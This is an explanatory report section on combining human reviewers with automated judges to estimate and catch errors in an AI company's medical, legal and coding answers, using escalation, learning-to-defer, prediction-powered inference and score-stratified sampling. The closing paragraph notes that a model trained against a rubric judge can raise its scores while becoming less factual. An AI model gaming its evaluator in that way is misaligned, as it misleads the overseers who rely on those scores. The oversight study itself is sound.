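### From generalist to specialist

The company can avoid most of the false alarms by hiring both a generalist and a specialist. The generalist reads every sampled answer, and the specialist reads only the 12% that the generalist marks as wrong. That costs an average of $40 + 0.12 × $100 = $52 per answer. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of errors and wrongly stop only 0.5% of correct answers. The table compares this plan with the others, including one in which a second specialist checks whatever the first marks as wrong.

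| Plan (invented) | Cost per answer | Cost × variance | Wrong answers stopped with $100,000 | Right answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist only | $100 | 10.65 | 36 | 48 |
| Generalist only | $40 | 16.90 | 60 | 240 |
| Generalist, then specialist | $52 | 4.67 | 42 | 9 |
| Specialist, then second specialist | $108 | 5.58 | 30 | 2 |

Escalation from generalist to specialist is better than using the specialist alone in every respect. It measures the error rate at less than half the cost, since false alarms cause most of the uncertainty when errors are rare. It is also less sensitive to a wrong guess about specificity. For stopping errors, the generalist alone is still better than escalation if withholding a right answer does less than 4 units of harm, or 8% of the harm from an average medical error.

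These figures depend on the two reviewers making independent mistakes, which is unlikely. A right answer that looks wrong to the generalist may look wrong to the specialist too, and the errors that a generalist catches are probably easier to spot than average. The specialist shouldn't see the generalist's verdict before giving their own, although knowing that an answer has been escalated is still a hint. But 20% of the escalated answers are wrong, compared with 4% of all answers, which should help the specialist stay alert.

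The specialist never sees the 40% of errors that the generalist misses. If the pair's real sensitivity were 45% instead of 54%, the company would estimate an error rate of 3.3% instead of 4%, and it couldn't detect the mistake from the escalated answers. As with the legal screen, the company also needs to check a random sample of the answers that the generalist passed. About 1.8% of these are wrong, so 100 reviews would find only one or two errors, and the company would need months of these checks to learn much.

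Generalists should also be able to escalate an answer because they are unsure about it. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online retail data that uses a cheap model and a slower reasoning model, and sends ambiguous cases to people. In a test with 1,405 cases, it flagged 21.7% for human review, including about half of those that neither model could solve. The cheap model was right on 39.7% of the flagged cases and the reasoning model on 33.8%, compared with 75% to 80% for both on the rest. Even choosing the better model every time would have given the right answer on only 79.1% of all the cases. An ambiguous case may therefore need a reviewer with different knowledge, because more effort from the same sort of reviewer may not help.

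Reviewers can sometimes work beyond their specialty if they have a reference answer. For *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists checked a program's grades of models' answers about 69 types of cancer. They saw the patient's details, the guideline's answer and the program's verdict, and judged whether the verdict was clinically appropriate. This let two people cover the whole field without subspecialty training in each cancer. But because they relied on the guideline's answer, they would probably miss an error in it, and seeing the program's verdict first encourages automation bias.

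The two oncologists each read 125 answers, including 25 that both read, so the study covered 225 answers with 250 readings. An overlap like this requires few extra readings to check whether reviewers apply the same standard, but the result is rough. If two reviewers agreed on 20 of 25 answers, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate would run from about 59% to 93%. The company could assign second readings to the answers where a disagreement would matter most, as long as it also chose some at random.

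### Comparative advantage

Some reviewers can work in more than one domain. Suppose reviewer A, a doctor who used to write software, prevents 12 units of harm an hour in medicine and 6 in coding. Reviewer B prevents 9 in medicine and 2 in coding. A is better than B in both domains, and A prevents more harm in medicine than in coding.

If each domain needs one reviewer, however, A should work in coding. With A in medicine and B in coding, they prevent 12 + 2 = 14 units an hour. If they swap, they prevent 6 + 9 = 15, because A prevents 3 more units than B in medicine but 4 more in coding. Economists call this comparative advantage. It matters only because someone has to cover coding. If both could work in medicine, they would prevent 21 units an hour.

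Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version for people and models that each handle a fixed share of the tasks. There is a price for each reviewer's time such that the best policy is to give every task to the reviewer with the highest value of:

Expected score on the task − price of the reviewer's time

If A's time has a shadow price of 3.5 and B's has a shadow price of zero, A's adjusted scores are 8.5 in medicine and 2.5 in coding. B's scores stay at 9 and 2, so medicine goes to B and coding to A. The shadow price is what the company loses when A spends an hour on one task and can't spend it on another, not what the company pays A.

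In practice nobody knows the right price in advance. Wu, Kher and Smyth raise a reviewer's price when that reviewer has received more than the planned share of tasks and lower it when the reviewer has received less. They also learn each reviewer's strengths along the way, but they assume that the correct answer becomes known after every task, and a company that reviews medical advice often never finds out which reviewer was right.

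Few people can judge both a drug dose and a piece of code, so comparative advantage will matter more often within a domain than across domains. For example, a senior lawyer may be much better than a junior one at contracts but only slightly better at data protection. The junior lawyer should then take the data protection questions.

### Limited hours and long queues

When reviewers have different numbers of hours, the company has an assignment problem. It must choose how many hours each reviewer spends in each domain to prevent the most harm, without exceeding anyone's hours or the work available. Suppose A has 30 hours and B has 40, and there are 50 hours of medical work and 20 of coding. The best allocation prevents 600 units of harm, with A doing all the coding and 10 hours of medicine, and B doing 40 hours of medicine. If A instead spent all 30 hours on medicine, B would do 20 hours of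 each, and together they would prevent 580. Spreadsheet software can solve much larger versions of this problem as long as hours can be split freely.

Assigning individual cases takes more information, because reviewers differ from case to case. Machine learning researchers study this as "learning to defer", in which a system either lets a model decide a case or passes it to a person. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, were among the first to include both the cost of errors and limits on each person's workload. Their system has three parts:

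- A model estimates how likely a bank account application is to be fraudulent.
- A second model predicts, from past decisions, how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly.
- A solver assigns a whole batch at once to get the most correct decisions, with errors weighted by cost, while keeping every analyst within a set number of cases.

Alves and colleagues compared assigning a whole batch of cases together with sending each case to the most promising analyst until that person's quota ran out. In one of six scenarios, errors cost 3.19 per 100 cases with batch assignment, 3.55 with one-at-a-time assignment, and 3.50 with random assignment, where one missed fraud costs 1. Across all scenarios, their system lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but in one scenario it was no better than random assignment.

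The nine analysts were simulated, so the result shows what the method can do when people's mistakes follow a pattern that a program can learn. The system also learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. At the invented company's prices, that many medical reviews would cost $290,000 per doctor, not including the cost of checking which were correct. A small company would do better to record each reviewer's broad strengths, such as paediatrics or contract law, than to predict their accuracy on each answer.

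Alves and colleagues point out that assigning cases by skill can also make the best reviewer look bad. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones, and another catches 80% and 40%. If the better reviewer gets all the hard cases and the other gets all the easy ones, their recorded catch rates will be 60% and 80%. A manager who trusted those records might dismiss the better reviewer. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which also provides fair data for updating the system.

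Later work drops some of these simplifications. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way to choose among several experts without training a deferral system. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy change with how much work they have already done, and sets both a minimum and a maximum workload.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue. Sending an answer to an expert delays everything behind it, so their system defers only if:

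Chance that the answer is wrong × cost of an error > cost of a review, including the extra waiting

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 50 units, and a review carries a penalty of 5 when the queue is empty and 20 when it is long. The system would then defer answers with more than a 10% chance of being wrong when the queue is empty, but only those with more than a 40% chance when it is long. In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions and a small model, allowing for the queue made no difference when experts finished each case before the next arrived, but it became essential when they worked more slowly.

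The system gets evidence about the model's reliability only from the answers it defers to experts. If it wrongly classifies a group of answers as safe, it stops deferring them and gets no evidence that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so that it keeps deferring until there is enough evidence to stop. A manager who stops reviewing coding after one good month runs the same risk. The method assumes that experts are always right, but the doctors and programmers in the studies described earlier sometimes made mistakes.

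### When the question itself is open

Two experts sometimes disagree without either making a mistake. In the myeloma study, the two oncologists gave the same answer to 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist reviewed the rest, and the study then kept 143 of them. The two answers were equivalent in 39.2% of these, and the difference had no clinical significance in another 36.4%. Only 12 questions (8.4%) involved a clinically significant disagreement.

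Settling disagreements this way is expensive. The study's 500 questions required about 1,000 first readings, plus 174 decisions by the senior haematologist. A company could save much of the senior expert's time by first asking the two reviewers whether their disagreement would change what happens to the patient or client.

The study also left out 31 questions after the haematologist's review. Leaving out the hardest disputes is a common way to get a clean answer key, but it probably makes a test easier than real work. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) instead kept its experts' disagreements as data, without settling them. Two oncologists judged whether the evidence supported statements about 50 lung cancer cases and explained each judgment in writing. The researchers had picked 30 of the cases because AI systems disagreed about them, so the oncologists' rate of disagreement can't be applied to ordinary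 questions.

The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't work for an open question, because it assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. More accurate reviewers don't help either. A company can let reviewers read each other's reasons and judge the answer again. If they still disagree, it should record the answer as contested and report the domain's error rate as a range. If 4% of the invented company's medical answers are clearly wrong and another 3% are contested, medicine's expected harm is between 20,000 and 35,000 units a month, so it could be above or below law's 30,000.

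When experts disagree about a medical question, reviewers can check before release whether the model's answer presents one side as settled. This is more useful than voting on the answer, because experts on both sides can agree to correct that error.

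## Using automated judges to stretch human review

Automated judges cost far less than people. At an invented price of $0.10 per answer, a judge could grade all 100,000 of the hypothetical company's monthly answers for $10,000, compared with $5.8 million for human reviewers. Some of its grades would be wrong, and the company wouldn't know how many or in which direction.

Evaluators often deal with this by comparing the judge with experts on a small set of answers, then relying on the judge alone if the two agree well enough. Kim objects that this discards the human ratings after the check, and that undetected errors can have serious consequences in clinical work. A judge with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the specialist in the earlier example would agree with a perfect expert on almost 95% of medical answers, but its ratings would still give an error rate more than twice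 the true one.

### Correcting the judge with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) keeps the human grades and uses them to correct the judge. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, describe the basic method, which works as follows:

- The judge grades every answer.
- People grade a random part of the answers.
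- On that part, the company compares the average human grade with the judge's average.
- It adds the difference to the judge's average over all answers.

Estimate = judge's average over all answers + (human average − judge's average, both on the reviewed answers)

Suppose the judge marks 6% of all medical answers wrong. In a random sample of 500, it marks 7% wrong and the doctors mark 4.8% wrong. The corrected estimate is 6 + (4.8 − 7) = 3.8%, whereas the doctors' grades alone would have given 4.8%. The judge marked a larger share of answers wrong in the sample than in the full set, and the correction removes some of the resulting sampling error.

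Because people review a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise. But the method treats the human verdict as the truth, so it can't correct the reviewers' own mistakes.

### How many answers people should read

Early versions of PPI took the number of human reviews as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the share of answers to send to people for the most precise estimate on a fixed budget:

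Share sent to people = √((judge cost ÷ human cost) × MSE ÷ (Var − MSE))

MSE is the average squared difference between the human grade and the judge's grade. If both can only mark an answer right or wrong, MSE is the share of answers on which they disagree. Var is the variance of the human grades, which is p(1 − p) for an error rate p. Sending fewer answers to people leaves money for the judge to grade more answers, but it also makes the correction less reliable. The formula gives the best balance between these two effects.

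In the invented company's medical domain, Var is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. If the judge disagrees with doctors on 3% of answers, the company should send doctors √(0.001 × 0.03 ÷ 0.0084), or about 6%, of the judged answers. Medicine's share under the Neyman split was $50,600, enough for 506 reviews. For the same money, the company could judge about 8,330 answers and have doctors read 498 of them, only eight fewer than without the judge. The resulting estimate would be as precise as one from about 626 doctor reviews alone, so the same precision would cost about 19% less.

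In coding, a judge that disagrees with experts on 10% of answers would cut the cost of equal precision by about 33%. That judge makes more than three times as many mistakes as the medical one but saves more money, because human grades vary much more in coding. The judge is useful only if:

MSE < Var × human cost ÷ (human cost + judge cost)

Otherwise the company should spend everything on human reviews. At the invented prices, the cost fraction is almost 1, so the judge helps this estimator only if it disagrees with experts on fewer than about 16% of coding answers, 9% of legal answers or 3.8% of medical answers.

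### Why rare errors make a judge less useful

A program that marked every medical answer right would disagree with doctors on only 4% of answers, although its grades would contain no information. A useful judge has to disagree less often than that, but when errors are rare, a few false alarms are enough to push its disagreement rate higher. Per 100 medical answers, the judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would miss only 0.4 errors but raise 4.8 false alarms. Its disagreement rate of 5.2% is too high for medicine, even though the same judge would be very useful in coding.

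The problem is worse for severe errors. If 0.5% of answers contain one, the judge's disagreements with experts must be limited to fewer than one answer in 200 to be rarer than the severe errors themselves.

The company can avoid much of this problem by giving the judge's grades less weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply each of the judge's grades by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, both in the overall average and in the correction. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the estimator described so far. The estimate stays right on average at any fixed weight. If people review answers at a constant rate, the best weight for right-or-wrong grades is the share of the judge's alarms that experts confirm.

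Suppose a medical judge catches two of the four errors in every 100 answers and also raises two false alarms. It disagrees with doctors on 4% of answers, so it is useless at full weight. Its best weight is ½ because half its alarms are correct. At that weight, the squared difference is ¼ for each of the four alarms and 1 for each of the two missed errors, a total of 3 per 100 answers. The judge with 3% disagreement has the same MSE, so this judge also saves about 19%. The program that marks everything right has the same 4% disagreement rate as this judge but wouldn't help at any weight.

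The next table shows the savings in each domain from using the judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, compared with using human reviewers alone to reach the same precision.

| Domain (invented) | Disagreement with experts | Saving at full weight | Best weight | Saving at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.0% | 58% | 0.82 | 62% |
| Law | 5.5% | 35% | 0.67 | 52% |
| Medicine | 5.2% | None | 0.43 | 33% |

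The judge's ratings match the experts' most often in medicine, but using the judge there saves the least human review. A company that chose where to use judges by their agreement with experts would therefore start in the wrong domain.

A real company would have to estimate Var, MSE and the weight. In some of their tests, Angelopoulos and colleagues spent 200 expensive grades estimating such quantities before the judge could save anything. They also tested a version that sends an answer to the expensive grader more often when the judge is likely to be wrong. In one comparison of two chatbots, this version reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive grader in that comparison was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the result doesn't show how much human work a judge saves. In a test with human grades, PPI improved precision, but reviewing uncertain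 answers more often added little over reviewing at a fixed rate.

### How few human reviews are enough

Kim starts from the number of human reviews a study would need without a judge and asks how many a judge could replace. The answer depends on R², the squared correlation between the human grades and what the judge's grades predict. It is 0 for a judge that gives no information and 1 for a perfect one. Rearranged, Kim's formula is:

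Human reviews = answers judged ÷ (1 + (answers judged ÷ reviews needed without a judge − 1) ÷ (1 − R²))

If a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge and R² is 0.7, judging 2,000 answers reduces the number to 65. Judging only 400 would still leave about 92. However many answers the judge grades, the number can't fall below:

Minimum human reviews = reviews needed without a judge × (1 − R²)

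In this example the minimum is 60, so judging another million answers would save at most five more reviews. A weak judge saves very little. With an R² of 0.1 and a target of 100 reviews, doubling the judged answers from 200 to 400 lowers human reviews only from 95 to 92.

The judge in the last table has an R² of about 0.67 in coding, 0.56 in law and 0.36 in medicine, so people would still have to do at least a third of the original reviews in coding and almost two thirds in medicine.

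A small pilot may overestimate R², leaving the study with too few human reviews. If the company plans 65 reviews because it expects an R² of 0.7, but the true value is 0.5, its estimate will be only as precise as one from about 126 reviews instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low R² or checking the result over a range of R² values.

A company could also have people review more of the kinds of answers that the judge grades badly. In Kim's example, two groups of 500 answers have R² values of 0.8 and 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews takes 94 reviews, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101. In Kim's comparisons, unequal rates saved at most 12.9%, when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, they saved just over 2%. A company with one judge and similar answers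 can therefore use a single rate and lose little.

### How a judge changes the split between domains

Kim assumes that human grades vary equally in both groups and that every review costs the same. Neither is true across coding, medicine and law, so the split of reviews between domains matters more than these savings suggest.

Stratified prediction-powered inference sets the correction and the judge's weight separately in each stratum, then combines the results in proportion to the strata's sizes. Fisch and colleagues show that it helps most when the judge's errors differ between strata. For example, a judge might be too lenient about legal answers and too strict about medical ones. A single correction would mix the two biases, and its value would depend on how many answers from each domain happened to be sampled. If the judge behaves the same way everywhere, the stratified method does only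 as well as ordinary PPI.

The best split of human reviews is similar to Neyman allocation, except that the standard deviation of the human grades is replaced by that of the difference between human and judge:

Reviews in a stratum ∝ size × standard deviation of (human grade − weight × judge's grade)

Reviewers should therefore go where the judge leaves the most uncertainty. For the invented company, the formula must also include harm weights and prices, as before. Suppose the company spends $10,000 running the judge from the last table on every answer and $90,000 on human reviewers.

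| | Coding | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews without a judge | 196 | 506 | 520 |
| Reviews with a judge | 139 | 501 | 429 |
| Share of human budget without a judge | 8% | 51% | 42% |
| Share of human budget with a judge | 6% | 56% | 38% |

The standard error of total harm falls from about 6,100 units to about 4,700 for the same total cost. Medicine keeps almost all of its reviews because the judge replaces the fewest there. The company could also save most of the $6,000 it spends on judging coding answers, because under the cost-optimal rule 139 coding reviews need only about 4,000 judged answers instead of 60,000.

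Fisch and colleagues tested their method with ten strata based on the judge's own scores. On a set of 2,727 machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the judge's scores gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings alone. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the correction and how much from sorting the summaries into strata.

### Sorting answers by score

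Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, separated the two effects. They used three collections of human preferences between answers, and human checks of 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. In their main comparisons, they used the judge's scores only to sort the answers into ten strata, then drew human labels in proportion to each stratum's size and averaged the labels.

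This simple method captured most of the benefit. Without the score strata, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher for the preference data and up to about three times as high for the question-answering systems. Once the answers were in strata, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. Finding that correction required all the human labels, so it couldn't be used in practice. When Liu and colleagues fitted a cautious correction to the labels they had sampled, the error ranged from 2.5% lower to 0.5% higher.

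Sorting answers by the judge's score and correcting the estimate with that score use the same information. Answers in one stratum have nearly the same score, so the score can explain little of the remaining difference between them. When Liu and colleagues didn't sort the preference data by score, a fitted correction cut the error by about 5% to 38%. For a judge that only marks answers right or wrong, sorting the answers into two groups has practically the same effect as correcting with the best weight.

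A company could therefore begin by grouping the answers in each domain by the automated judge's score, using five to ten groups, and drawing human reviews from each group in proportion to its size. It wouldn't need a correction formula or a pilot to estimate the weight. With few reviews, it should use fewer groups. For example, 100 reviews spread over 40 groups left 30 groups with only two reviews each. The tests didn't cover medical or legal advice and didn't weight errors by harm, so the size of the gain in those domains is uncertain.

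### When confident scores misdirect reviewers

If the judge is reliable about some groups of answers, the company can move reviewers from those groups to others. This makes fuller use of a good judge than splitting reviews proportionally. Liu and colleagues tried moving reviewers this way, using the judge's stated probabilities to estimate how much human labels would vary in each group. Compared with a proportional split, squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, and rose for the other six, by as much as 71.7%.

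The best result came from a system whose five lowest-scoring strata had no variation in their human labels, so moving reviewers elsewhere lost nothing. The worst came from a system where the answers in the highest-scoring stratum looked almost certain to be correct, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5. People accepted only 77% of those answers.

The same risk exists in the invented company's medical domain. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 8.4% of medical answers. The table shows four ways to divide 500 medical reviews between flagged and unflagged answers, and how each performs if the judge catches only half the errors instead of 90%. Each figure is the squared error of the estimated error rate, compared with that of a simple random sample.

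| Reviews (invented) | Judge catches 90% of errors | Judge catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 100% | 100% |
| In proportion to the size of each group | 64% | 88% |
| 204 flagged, 296 unflagged | 27% | 86% |
| 400 flagged, 100 unflagged | 53% | 241% |

The split in the third row is best if the judge catches 90% of errors, and it still does well if the judge catches only half. The last row shows what can happen if the company trusts the judge too much. Most of the missed errors are among the unflagged answers, and each of the 100 reviews of those answers represents about 93 of them. With a moderate split, unequal review rates can save far more here than the 12.9% in Kim's comparisons, because unflagged answers vary much less than flagged ones.

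Treating the judge as less confident than its stated probabilities suggest usually helps. Liu and colleagues found that making those probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 cases, while moving them closer together lowered it in 20. Ma and Candès instead learn from the data how strongly the chance of requesting a human label should depend on the model's uncertainty. In a comparison of heart enlargement between older and younger patients, their method made human labels of chest X-rays as useful as nearly three times as many labels, but labeling X-rays is a different task from judging written advice.

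Methods that choose individual answers for review can look better than they are when compared with a weak baseline. For 18 of the 19 systems, one such method beat a version of itself that chose answers at random, but it beat proportional sampling within score strata for only four. It also exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs because it controlled only the average number of labels.

A more precise estimate for each system doesn't always lead to a better decision. With 250 labels per system, moving reviewers according to the judge's confidence reduced the error for most systems, but the chance of picking the wrong system as the best of the 19 rose from 0.93% to 2.79%. With 100 labels, that chance rose from 10.10% to 14.21%.

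A pilot can show where human labels vary, and Liu and colleagues found that averaging a pilot-based split of human review with a score-based one reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems. But the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A company that has to show a hospital or regulator that its system meets a limit should fix the split in advance and check its intervals on old, fully labelled data.

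### Medical judges and unexpected errors

Medical evaluators often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a clinical error. They took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or a missing safety instruction. The judge then scored both versions against the same rubric. Across three medical benchmarks, the two versions often got the same score, including in one example where the error was a hundredfold overdose.

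Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked the inserted errors in 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the pairs.

Rubrics work best when a criterion checks the fact that the answer gets wrong. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues measured how often the judge scored a correct answer above its hallucinated version, counting ties as half. On difficult cases with very specific rubrics, the score was 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they removed the criteria that check specific facts, the score fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

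A rubric can't list every false statement a model might add. NOHARM's automated judge could rely on a prepared list of actions for each case, but no such list exists for a new question from a user. A company should therefore not assume that a judge will perform as well on its own traffic as it did on a benchmark.

Farrow and colleagues caught some of the missed errors by adding criteria for known error types, and others by checking claims against retrieved documents. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers. When errors are as rare as in the medical example, even a small rise in false alarms can cancel the benefit of catching more errors, unless the company lowers the judge's weight.

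### Legal and coding judges

The software that Das and colleagues used to check legal answers is also an automated judge. It missed most contradictions and raised many false alarms, disagreeing with their expert on about 10% of the labelled claims. The limit at full weight would be about 3.6%. Its R² was about 0.02, so by Kim's formula it could replace at most 2% of the human reviews, even if it graded an unlimited number of claims.

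In coding, the judge can be a test or a scanner instead of a language model. These programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they find only the faults they were designed to find. The common scanners in Blain and Noiseux's study missed nearly all the proven faults. When a service has few vulnerabilities, a scanner that rarely flags anything may agree with reviewers on most programs but still replace almost none of their work.

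A judge's reliability can also vary within one domain. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa), depending on which of 21 qualities they were rating. An average over all 21 would hide the qualities that still need human reviewers.

### Judges' severity ratings

Deciding how much harm an error could do seems harder for automated judges than deciding whether an answer is wrong. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five language models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models used the scale very differently. Compared with the five-model average, Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm were 2.08 times as high, Nemotron-30B's scores for privacy harm were 2.33 times as high, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for harm from false or incomplete information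 were 0.40 times as high. The paper also cites a study in which different models' absolute scores had an agreement of 0.042, where 0 is chance level.

If a judge's scores are too low by the same factor in every domain, the error cancels out when the company compares domains, but if they are too low in only one domain, the company will split its reviewers wrongly. Suppose a judge scores medical harm at 0.40 times its correct value but rates coding and legal harm correctly. Medicine's harm weight would fall from 50 to 20 and its expected harm from 20,000 units to 8,000, so medicine would move from second place to last, behind coding.

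Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa take the median of the five scores, which limits the effect of one or two unusual models. But the median can't correct a mistake that most of the models share, and agreement among models isn't evidence that doctors would agree with them. For now, a company should probably have human reviewers choose the severity class of each error they confirm. This takes little extra time, since they have already read the answer.

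A judge can also become less reliable over time. Fisch and colleagues warn that its scores may stop being a good measure once developers adjust their model to raise them. Farrow and colleagues cite work in which training a model on rubric scores made its answers more complete but less factual. If developers use the same judge in training and evaluating the model, an R² from before an upgrade may be much too high afterwards, so evaluators should estimate R² again in the new pilot after each upgrade.
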